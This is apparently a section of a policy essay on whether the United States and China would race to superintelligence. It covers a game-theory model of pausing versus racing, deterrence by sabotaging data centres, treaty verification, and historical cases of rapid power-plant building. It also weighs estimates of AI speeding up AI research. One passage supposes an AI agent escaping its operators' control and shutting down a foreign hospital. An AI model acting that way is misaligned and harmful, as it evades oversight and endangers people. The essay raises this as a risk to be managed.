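- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 a safe win by the rival is as good as one's own.
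- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance can override the capability gap.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does.

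They assume that a state which pauses has a safety level of 1 and a state which races has one of 0.85. The winner's safety level is the chance that its superintelligence stays under control, so a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is 50 percent when they are level. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. With σ = 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82 percent.

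Each state then compares its expected payoffs. Writing s for its own safety level and s′ for its rival's, the payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives one state the following payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
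|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome, even though both states would do better if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. When C is 5, each state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and it is the same as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. When C is 10, each state does better to pause even if its rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. According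 to the formulas, the boundaries between these three situations are at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9 when the states are evenly matched.

The remaining situation, Subversion, arises only when one side has a clear lead. If the gap is 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time when both sides make the same choice, and 62 percent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. At C = 2, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. On these numbers, Aschenbrenner was right that a comfortable leader can be cautious, but the laggard may then be reckless. The laggard pauses only if C is above about 3.6.

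A pause is easier to sustain if the prize is smaller or luck matters more. When the states are evenly matched, lowering the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising the role of luck, σ, to 0.2 has about the same effect. Anyone who doubts that a lead would be decisive therefore has a further reason to think a pause could hold.

### How much depends on the 15 percent

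Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure themselves. They cite surveys in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was often about 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. They also cite an earlier group that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Their figure falls within this range, but they did not calculate it. The surveys also do not measure how much risk racing adds compared with pausing, which is the quantity the model requires.

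The same number also sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by it. If the risk were 5 percent and the gain in speed fell in proportion, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would become stable at C = 2.9 instead of 1.6. If the risk were 5 percent but racing brought the same speed as before, the pause would become stable at C = 6.8. A government that regards the safety work it skips as mostly paperwork would expect the second case, and could reasonably race at values of C that would make Roussel and colleagues stop.

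The existence of the four situations is therefore better established than any claim about which one the world is in. "Pausing" in the model is also milder than the word suggests, because a pausing state keeps developing superintelligence, only more carefully, and can still win. If both states pause, one of them still gets the prize. Under a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence, neither state would get the 0.50 in the table.

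Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit on AI safety that year, and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. These show rising concern among researchers, voters and the governments of the time, but they are weak evidence of concern in Trump's government. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it is safe. Leonard Dung helped write this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the account of the three dangers, so these works are not independent of one another.

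*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses another formal model to reach the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two results can be reconciled, because a shared catastrophe deters a state only if its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If the rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, the expected harm is the same whether the state races or pauses, so it gives the state no reason to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely, so its restraint always lowers the risk.

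### What a rival sees in a power plant

A security dilemma exists when one state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe, so they take similar steps. Building electricity supply for AI could easily create one because the projects are large, slow to build and visible. A country could hardly hide a 5 GW site with its transmission lines, transformers and cooling equipment, though it might hide a new algorithm.

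A rival can see how large such a site is but not what it is for, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, design weapons or train a superintelligence. Planners whose job is to assume the worst will build more of their own, and the other side will then see their new plants as evidence of a threat. In its "Electron Gap" argument, OpenAI already cites China's new plants as a reason for American mobilisation. In the 2013 model, seeing each other's strength can also make hostile rivals take more risks when they are close in capability.

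Large sites are also exposed to attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a state builds up the electricity, water, chips and skilled workers that AI needs while an adversary tries to degrade them. Its model has no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. But on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another data centre in Bahrain. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets and threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates, but did not do so.

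The strikes are good evidence that cheap drones can reach very expensive computers, but they offer little support for the preventive war that Katzke and Futerman describe, because nothing in this account suggests that Iran was trying to stop a superintelligence project. Clancy and Naugle add that, instead of using force, an adversary could encourage local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that serve them.

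A power plant isn't provocative in itself, and one that supplies homes and factories as well as data centres gives a rival less cause for alarm than a fenced-off complex that politicians have promised will beat China. Opponents of racing can therefore support much of the same construction and object mainly to its stated purpose and to the concentration of electricity supply at a few dedicated sites.

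### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers hope that the exposure of data centres to attack can deter countries from seeking a monopoly through superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no country tries because it knows its rivals can sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

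The three say they are not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They believe that states already have the means and the motive to threaten such projects, and they want to make the resulting standoff stable. Katzke and Futerman start from almost the same facts but think the standoff could lead to war. The two sides disagree about whether states would understand the threat in time and believe it.

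Critics doubt that sabotage would work or that it would stay limited. Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major project, while physical strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. The critics they cite include Wildeford and Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that deterrence would at most slow AI development and would risk escalation.

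The nuclear comparison also has an important flaw. A state knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but it would have to judge from imprecise evidence whether a rival's ordinary AI progress had become a bid for dominance. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterward it could no longer punish the rival, but acting too soon would mean attacking a company that was only training a better chatbot.

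### The problem of checking

The best reply from supporters of racing is that no country can trust another to stop. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

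This reply combines two objections that call for different answers. In the Preemption situation, each state would rather break a pause than keep it, so verification can't make the pause hold. Aschenbrenner assumes this situation when he argues that each side would gain too much by breaking out of a treaty. In the Trust situation, both states want the pause and may lack only a way to verify it. The objection that nobody can check what the Chinese are doing matters most here, and whether anyone can check is partly a technical question.

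Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they believe that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, conditions under which inspection has worked for other technologies. That belief is hard to reconcile with the current industry, in which the American companies nearest the frontier are commercial firms that want gigawatts of power both to train models and to serve customers.

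As long as the most advanced training runs need gigawatts, a treaty could limit the size of sites, and inspectors could find the large ones by their power lines and cooling plants. They could not tell from these what the chips were computing. Better algorithms would also make electricity use a less reliable sign of advanced training over time. If training efficiency improves 3.2-fold each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a run that needs 1 GW today would need about 10 MW in four years, which is easy to hide in an industrial estate. Progress might slow during a pause, but Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

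They therefore put more hope in shared safety research, which needs no inspectors. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing reduces the danger of a race without requiring either side to leave it.

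### Pacing and talking in 2026

The September 2026 appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk for slower development fit the trust dilemma fairly well, because competitors who ask everybody to slow down are at least claiming to prefer a common pause to a common race. But an appeal is easy to make and binds nobody. Trump refused, giving the race as his reason. Opponents of racing had feared that the rivalry itself would become an argument against precaution in this way.

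Eleven days after that refusal, his government agreed to talk to China about the risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' statements. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The official American term covers ordinary AI, so the name does not commit either government to discussing superintelligence in the older sense.

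If an AI agent escaped its operators' control and shut down a foreign hospital, the country affected might mistake the accident for an attack, and a prompt warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had given no starting date and had not explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

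In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had established an AI dialogue and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging test methods is close to the shared safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend, but it would not limit computing power or electricity, or let either country check that the other had slowed down.

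Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is most fragile when rivals are nearly level. It then holds over a wide range of costs only if each side expects the other to keep it.

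## The case that state capacity decides, and the record of earlier races

Supporters and opponents of racing mostly agree that a government will build faster if it believes it is in a race. Those who hold the third position, that state capacity matters more than motive, doubt this. Governments often fail to do things they want very much, and one that wants power plants still needs turbines, welders and a county's consent to a transmission line. On this view, rivalry helps most where a state is already able to build.

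Veto points account for much of what holds a state back. These are courts, agencies, utilities or localities that can stop or delay a project by refusing it. A rival's progress may persuade some of them to give way, but others have no reason to, since a farmer whose land lies in the path of a power line, for example, loses it no matter who leads in AI.

### War and the growth of states

Research on rivalry and state capacity mostly concerns war and taxation, because war is the most intense form of rivalry and tax records go back centuries. Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that war created the European state almost by accident. To defeat his rivals, a ruler needed soldiers, food and money. To get them, he had to employ tax collectors and accountants, and disarm or buy off local lords. The offices they staffed remained after the war and made the next one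 easier to pay for. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and taxes raised in wartime rarely fell back to their old level.

In Tilly's account, the wars that built tax administrations also gave subjects something to bargain with. Where subjects resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, which limited what later rulers could do. Tilly offered this as a framework and admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

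The economists Besley and Persson (2009) modelled part of the argument in *The origins of state capacity*. They distinguish fiscal capacity, the ability to tax, from legal capacity, the ability to support markets, and treat both as the result of past investment. A government that neglected them ten years ago can't choose certain policies today. In their model, a state invests more when its people have a common interest in some public good, such as defence against an outside enemy, and when its politics are stable.

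External threats do not always lead states to build strong tax systems. Many states in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa faced such threats in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and did not build them. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* collects scholars' explanations. Rivalry may strengthen states only where the state is already fairly capable, where dense population makes losing territory more damaging, where society is cohesive or its institutions inclusive, or where winning wars depends on money.

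### Which states war strengthened

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, tested a theory that combines two of these conditions. In their model, two rulers decide how far to take tax collection away from local power holders, which costs more in a divided country than in a cohesive one. They may then fight, and the winner takes the loser's revenue. What they do depends on how much money matters in war:

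- If it matters little, the threat of war discourages both. A ruler who has raised more revenue has more to lose and is hardly any safer.
- If it matters more, the ruler of the cohesive country invests and the ruler of the divided one gives up, because catching up would cost more than the better odds are worth.
- If it matters enormously, both invest.

Gennaioli and Voth compared this with the outcomes of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 and with the revenues of 17 states. They measured tax pressure as revenue per person divided by the daily urban wage, so that a rich country would not look capable just because it had more to tax. They measured division by combining the number of separate states on a country's territory in 1300, its area and its ethnic diversity.

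The richer side won fewer than half of battles before 1650, but it usually won after that, when cannon, modern fortresses and standing armies had made war much more expensive. The larger its advantage in revenue, the better its odds. Tax burdens also diverged. Between 1500 and 1780, the tax burden per person in England rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650, the tax burden fell from one fifty-year period to the next in 33 percent of cases for divided states and 12.5 percent for cohesive ones. When a country's neighbours were often at war, its revenue tended to grow faster than average if it was cohesive and more slowly if it was divided.

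Poland is the extreme case. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780. Reform failed because any member of the assembly of nobles could veto it. Poland had about as strong a motive to reform as a state can have, since its neighbours were preparing to divide it up, which they eventually did.

The evidence is thin for a study of so many battles. Gennaioli and Voth say they are looking for correlations and do not claim to identify causes. Only 38 of the battles in their statistical analysis took place before 1650, and only 19 of its 53 observations of tax revenue come from divided states, so the 33 percent figure must rest on a handful of cases. Taxing peasants is also different from building power plants. But the finding gives the third position a definite prediction, that the same rivalry should speed up construction in a state that can already build and may do little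 in one that can't.

### Two kinds of state power

Dictatorships will not necessarily build fastest, even if nobody can refuse them, because a government also needs the ability to carry out its decisions. The sociologist Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two things that people mean by a strong state. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. The Chinese emperor could in theory do as he liked with any subject, but had trouble reaching most of them. A modern democracy cannot seize a citizen's house at will, but it can deduct tax from her wages before she is paid.

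Building a large power plant requires infrastructural power above all: land registers, engineers, accurate accounts, and officials who carry out the ministry's decisions. Despotic power helps the state remove people who refuse to move. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably sacrificed some infrastructural power to get more despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. He makes this claim in a parenthesis and gives no figures, so it is only a hypothesis.

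Mann also pointed out that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy and fast communication, belong to society as a whole. A state whose companies can build quickly may therefore be able to do so too, provided it knows how to direct or pay them.

### A contest with a limit

Suppose that state A in Tullock's contest can spend at most 10, because courts, equipment queues and a shortage of engineers stop it there, while its rival B has no limit. If A spends its 10, B should keep spending until V × 10/(10 + b)² = 1, which gives

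b = √(10V) − 10.

A's chance of winning is then √(10/V), so it falls as the prize grows:

| Prize (V) | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 21.6 | 32% |
| 400 | 10 | 53.2 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Up to a prize of 40, the limit makes no difference, since neither state would want to spend more than 10. Above 40, A spends all it can, and its odds worsen as the prize grows. In the version of the model with r = 2, where small differences in effort count for more, A's chance of winning is 14 percent at a prize of 100 and about 5.5 percent at 400. A government that builds slowly therefore hurts its own chances if it convinces its rival that superintelligence is worth everything.

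Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, analysed Tullock contests between rivals with limited budgets. Power plants also come in whole units, so B may be unable to spend exactly 21.6. Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, found that restricting the choice of effort changes the result little when two rivals are identical, but that this no longer holds if they value the prize differently.

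The best reply to this argument is that A's limit is partly A's own choice. Parliaments can shorten permit procedures, train electricians and pay for turbine factories, and a larger prize gives them more reason to do so. In the model, when the prize is 100, A can match B by raising its limit from 10 to 25, which increases its expected gain from 21.6 to 25, an improvement of only 3.4. When the prize is 400, A has to raise its limit from 10 to 100 to match B, and its expected gain rises from 53.2 to 100, an improvement of 46.8. Reform is therefore almost fourteen times as valuable when the prize is four times as large. If the political trouble of reform were equivalent to a loss of 5, A would refuse reform at a prize of 100 and accept it at 400.

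This agrees with Besley and Persson, who argue that a common threat encourages a state to invest in its own capacity, and with the case in Gennaioli and Voth's model where money matters so much that even divided states reform. But the model leaves out time. European states took generations to build their tax systems, while some forecasts put superintelligence only a few years away. The reply works only if a threat raises the limit before the race is over. The best evidence on this is likely to come from times when governments tried to build electricity supply in a hurry.

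### The Tennessee Valley and Oak Ridge

In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, to control floods and produce electricity in a poor part of the South, not to compete with a foreign rival. TVA took about two and a half years to build its first dam, Norris. During World War II it built Douglas Dam in little more than a year, from early 1942 to early 1943, with crews working around the clock. Practice explains some of the difference, because TVA had just finished the similar Cherokee Dam and could reuse its plans and equipment. But the war also sped up construction, and few comparisons of the same builder in peace and war are as close as this one.

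The war also overcame opposition in Congress. Kenneth McKellar, a powerful senator from Tennessee, had opposed Douglas Dam because it would flood good farmland, and Congress approved it only after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But TVA had overcome its greater obstacles in peacetime. Private power companies fought it in the courts through the 1930s, lost in the Supreme Court in 1936 and 1939, and then sold it their main business in Tennessee. When the war came, TVA already had engineers, construction crews, a transmission network and the legal right to take land.

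The Manhattan Project chose Oak Ridge in 1942 partly because TVA's power was nearby. Its factories there separated the uranium that can be used in a bomb from the much more common kind. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, some residents learned they had to leave when they found notices nailed to their fence posts that autumn, and the evictions were complete a year later. A few sued over the price of their land, but the law let the government take possession before the price was settled, so the lawsuits did not delay the work.

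The project also built its own power station for K-25, the largest of the uranium factories. According to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, workers began the first boiler in October 1943 and had the first turbine running by 15 April 1944. The finished station had 14 turbine generators with a combined rating of 238 MW, less than the 300 MW that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips draws. But few builders today could have a turbine running six months after starting on the boiler.

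Popular histories describe a much larger achievement. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge on completion was using nearly one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* repeats the figure but applies it to the whole period from 1943 to 1945. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* checked the figure against project and TVA records and official national statistics. The article *Kilowatts to Kilotons* calls the figure "grossly in error".

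A rough calculation shows why. The United States generated about 270 TWh in 1945, and a seventh of that is an average of 4.4 GW, or more than 18 stations the size of the one at K-25. If that station and Norris Dam, now rated at 132 MW, had both run at full power all year, they would have produced 3.2 TWh, or 1.2 percent of the national total. Oak Ridge could also draw on the rest of TVA's network, so this is not a strict upper limit, but the true share was probably around 1 percent. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a state can supply a few hundred megawatts to a single site very quickly, but not that it can redirect a large part of a country's electricity in three years.

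Money hardly constrained the Manhattan Project. Congress voted about $2 billion for the bomb, though most members did not know what the money was for, and the project's most urgent orders could take priority over almost everything else in the war economy. Secrecy kept opposition from forming. The German programme never came close to a bomb, but American fear of it drove the project as effectively as a close rival would have.

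In 1978 the Supreme Court ordered TVA to stop work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter, protected under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Congress then exempted the dam, and TVA closed its gates in 1979. The law had given courts a new way to block federal projects, but Congress could still exempt individual ones. By then TVA had also used up most of the good dam sites.

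### Power for the enrichment plants

This time the United States had a real rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over weapons production, built new enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio. The plants used enormous amounts of electricity to pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, one after another.

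*Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that the AEC used 6.7 percent of American electrical power by 1957, in a passage reproduced in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. National generation was then about 700 TWh a year, so the AEC's use averaged roughly 5 GW. For people who want to build power for AI, this is a better precedent than wartime Oak Ridge, because the AEC's share was several times Oak Ridge's and not far below the tenth of American electricity that Anthropic's 50 GW would use. The expansion took about seven years, in a country whose electricity supply was already doubling every decade.

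Federal ownership was not essential. TVA supplied a large part of the power for Paducah and Oak Ridge, but the AEC turned to private companies for Portsmouth. In October 1952 a group of regional utilities founded the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC), which signed a 25-year contract with the AEC the same month. OVEC and its subsidiary built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio (1,086 MW) and Clifty Creek in Indiana (1,303 MW). Both were generating in 1955 and complete by 1956, less than four years after the contract was signed. Together they had ten times the capacity of the K-25 power station.

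The contract served much the same purpose as public ownership did in Tennessee. Utilities normally hesitate to build for a single customer that might leave, but the AEC's promise to buy power for 25 years made it safe to lend them the money. The utilities supplied the engineers, and their manufacturers were used to large orders. The law did not hold up construction. Congress did not require federal environmental impact statements until 1970. Federal control of air pollution was only beginning in 1955, and people downwind had few ways to object.

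Rivalry explains why the AEC wanted the power, but it explains less well why the power came so quickly, since the same utilities were building other plants for ordinary customers at a similar pace. The state added money and a credible promise. A technology company with enough money can make the same promise today, but it cannot restore the law of 1952 or the factories that were then making turbines for a fast-growing market.

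Enrichment at Portsmouth stopped in 2001, and the government ended its power agreement with OVEC in 2003. The coal plants built to meet that demand kept running. In 2019, about six decades after the plants were built, Ohio's legislature made the state's electricity customers, who had no say in building them, cover some of their losses.

### Two answers to the oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and several other countries. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. This was an outside threat rather than a race, but it allows a comparison that the wartime cases don't, because two rich democracies faced the same shock and both announced that they would respond by building new energy supply.

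France was generating almost 40 percent of its electricity from oil. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a programme of nuclear power plants, and work on the first sites started the same year. Nuclear power supplied about 8 percent of French electricity in 1973 and about 75 percent in 1990, when the country had about 56 GW of nuclear capacity.

Most of what made this possible already existed. The state had nationalised the electricity industry in 1946 and put nearly all of it into one company, Électricité de France (EDF), which planned, ordered and ran the plants. By 1970 EDF had given up on a French reactor design and chosen an American one that a French manufacturer could build under licence. It was already building reactors of that type before the shock, and the plan multiplied the orders. Repeating the same design kept the crews and factories busy. EDF borrowed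 heavily, at home and abroad, and lenders trusted it because the state backed it.

Many people in France opposed the nuclear programme. In July 1977 a protester died when police broke up a large demonstration against a reactor at Creys-Malville. In Brittany, villagers at Plogoff resisted a planned plant for years until François Mitterrand cancelled it after winning the presidency in 1981. But opponents had almost no formal means of blocking a plant themselves. Parliament never voted on Messmer's plan, and a local inquiry could record objections but not stop a project.

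The French nuclear programme also overshot demand. Early plans were for as many as 170 reactors by 2000. France stopped at about a third of that number, but by 1990 it had more capacity than it needed at many hours of the day. The fleet produced about 314 TWh that year, a capacity factor of 64 percent, and France exported some of the electricity.

Richard Nixon announced Project Independence on television on 7 November 1973. He invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme and promised that the United States would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. Imports supplied about 35 percent of the oil the country used in 1973 and about 47 percent in 1977. In January 1975 his successor, Gerald Ford, told Congress that he envisaged 200 large nuclear plants and 150 large coal plants within ten years. The number of operating reactors rose by about 40 over those ten years. Utilities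 cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1975 through 1978.

The United States had the engineering ability to build reactors. Its nuclear capacity grew from about 23 GW in 1973 to about 100 GW in 1990, a larger increase than France's. But it added only a third as much per inhabitant as France did. Utilities had ordered most of those plants before the oil shock, and the emergency itself led to very little new nuclear capacity.

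Dozens of utilities, most of them private, had to raise the money for American reactors, and state regulators decided how much of it they could recover from customers. When high prices and recession slowed the growth of electricity demand and interest rates rose, each company had good reason to cancel its reactors, and a president could not order it to build them. Federal courts had required the AEC since 1971 to examine each reactor's environmental effects thoroughly. Congress then broke up the AEC, and two new agencies took over its work in January 1975. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979 made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

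In the United States, the shock at most hastened a decision that was already close, to stop lawsuits from blocking the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. Environmental suits had held up the pipeline for years. In July 1973, before the embargo began, the Senate voted by a margin of one to bar nearly all further court challenges to it. Nixon signed the bar into law in November, a month into the embargo, and oil was flowing by 1977.

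The comparison favours the third position, but France had a stronger motive as well as fewer obstacles, so it cannot fully separate the two effects. France had little oil or gas of its own and a declining coal industry, while the United States had plenty of all three fuels. It is not known what EDF would have done with American coal reserves.

French state capacity did not last either. EDF started building a reactor at Flamanville in Normandy in 2007 and did not connect it to the grid until December 2024, although the company was still state-owned. Before Flamanville, France had gone years without starting a reactor and had lost many of the people who knew how to build one. States lose this kind of capacity when they don't use it regularly, and a new rivalry won't restore it at once.

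### The mobilisations that failed

Oak Ridge and the Messmer plan are famous because they worked, so a list of famous cases makes mobilisation look more reliable than it is. A fairer test would take every time a government declared such an emergency and count the plants that were built. European history has the same bias. As Tilly observed, states that put too little effort into war tended to disappear, so a study of the survivors will find that war strengthened states. Gennaioli and Voth partly avoid this bias by including Poland and the Ottoman Empire.

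Failures are easy to find. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration signed a contract with two private utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, for a coal plant of about 600 MW at West Memphis, Arkansas. It was to replace power that TVA was sending to the AEC. The agency, the rival and the decade were the same as for OVEC, but this plant threatened TVA's territory. TVA's supporters in Congress attacked it until the city of Memphis decided to build its own plant and Eisenhower cancelled the contract in 1955.

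After a second oil shock in 1979, Jimmy Carter asked Congress for an Energy Mobilization Board that could hurry important projects past slow regulators, which would have addressed the problem of veto points in general. The House of Representatives rejected it in June 1980, while Americans were being held hostage in Iran and petrol prices were at a record high. That month Congress created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to make the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. The price of oil then fell, and at the end of 1985 Congress voted to close the corporation, which had fallen far short of its target.

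Public ownership did not guarantee success. TVA planned 17 reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and had abandoned eight of them by 1984, after spending billions of dollars. It started work on the second reactor at its Watts Bar plant in 1973 and finished it in 2016. TVA was still a federal corporation with cheap credit and the power to take land, but demand had slowed and its costs had risen sharply.

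These failures also expose a weakness in the third position. If a state counts as capable because it built something, then the claim that capable states build is true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by measuring capacity before the test begins, as Gennaioli and Voth did when they counted the states that had existed on each territory in 1300. The cases after 1973 are harder to judge. The United States had about 23 GW of reactors running that year and France had roughly 3 GW, so the United States looked like the more capable builder if judged by experience. Anyone who had used that measure would have picked the wrong country. France's advantage was that a single owner could place orders for years ahead and few opponents could stop it.

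## Would a lead in superintelligence be decisive?

The case for racing to superintelligence rests on the benefits of being first, whereas the value of the reactors France ordered in 1974 did not depend on whether Germany or Japan built any. The first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others only if its lead grows quickly, if rivals cannot copy what it has, and if its advantage is enough to overcome a country with nuclear weapons. The evidence on these points is uneven. Researchers can partly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and several groups track how far Chinese models trail American ones, but nobody can test whether a superintelligence could defeat a fleet of nuclear-armed submarines.

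### How fast a lead would grow

Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI speeding up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself. By 2026 AI was clearly helping with this research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collected the laboratories' reports in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

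More code is not the same as more research, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated their gain at only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped adding people and computing power. This "self-sustaining acceleration" happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

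- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, which gives 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms** is about 6.5. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- **The response of research to capability** is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. Nobody has measured it directly.

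The product exceeds 1 if each index point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Each point added about 9 percent if productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, or about 4 percent if it doubled.

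At 9 percent the product is about 0.56. If it stayed there, feedback would make adding people and chips yield about 2.3 times as much progress, but progress would slow once a laboratory stopped adding them. That would help the leader a good deal without producing an intelligence explosion.

The result depends heavily on the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, which some estimates put as high as tenfold. If the gain is tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. However, research effort may now be more than tripling because so much computing is devoted to AI coding, and that would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each index point to be worth more as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

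Other inputs could still hold the acceleration back. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on. The acceleration might also be narrow, because AI improves fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A country that pulled far ahead in those fields could become very good at hacking but would still need factories to make drones.

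*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and shows that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Followers would then advance along with the leader, which could make a lead less decisive.

### How long a lead stays exclusive

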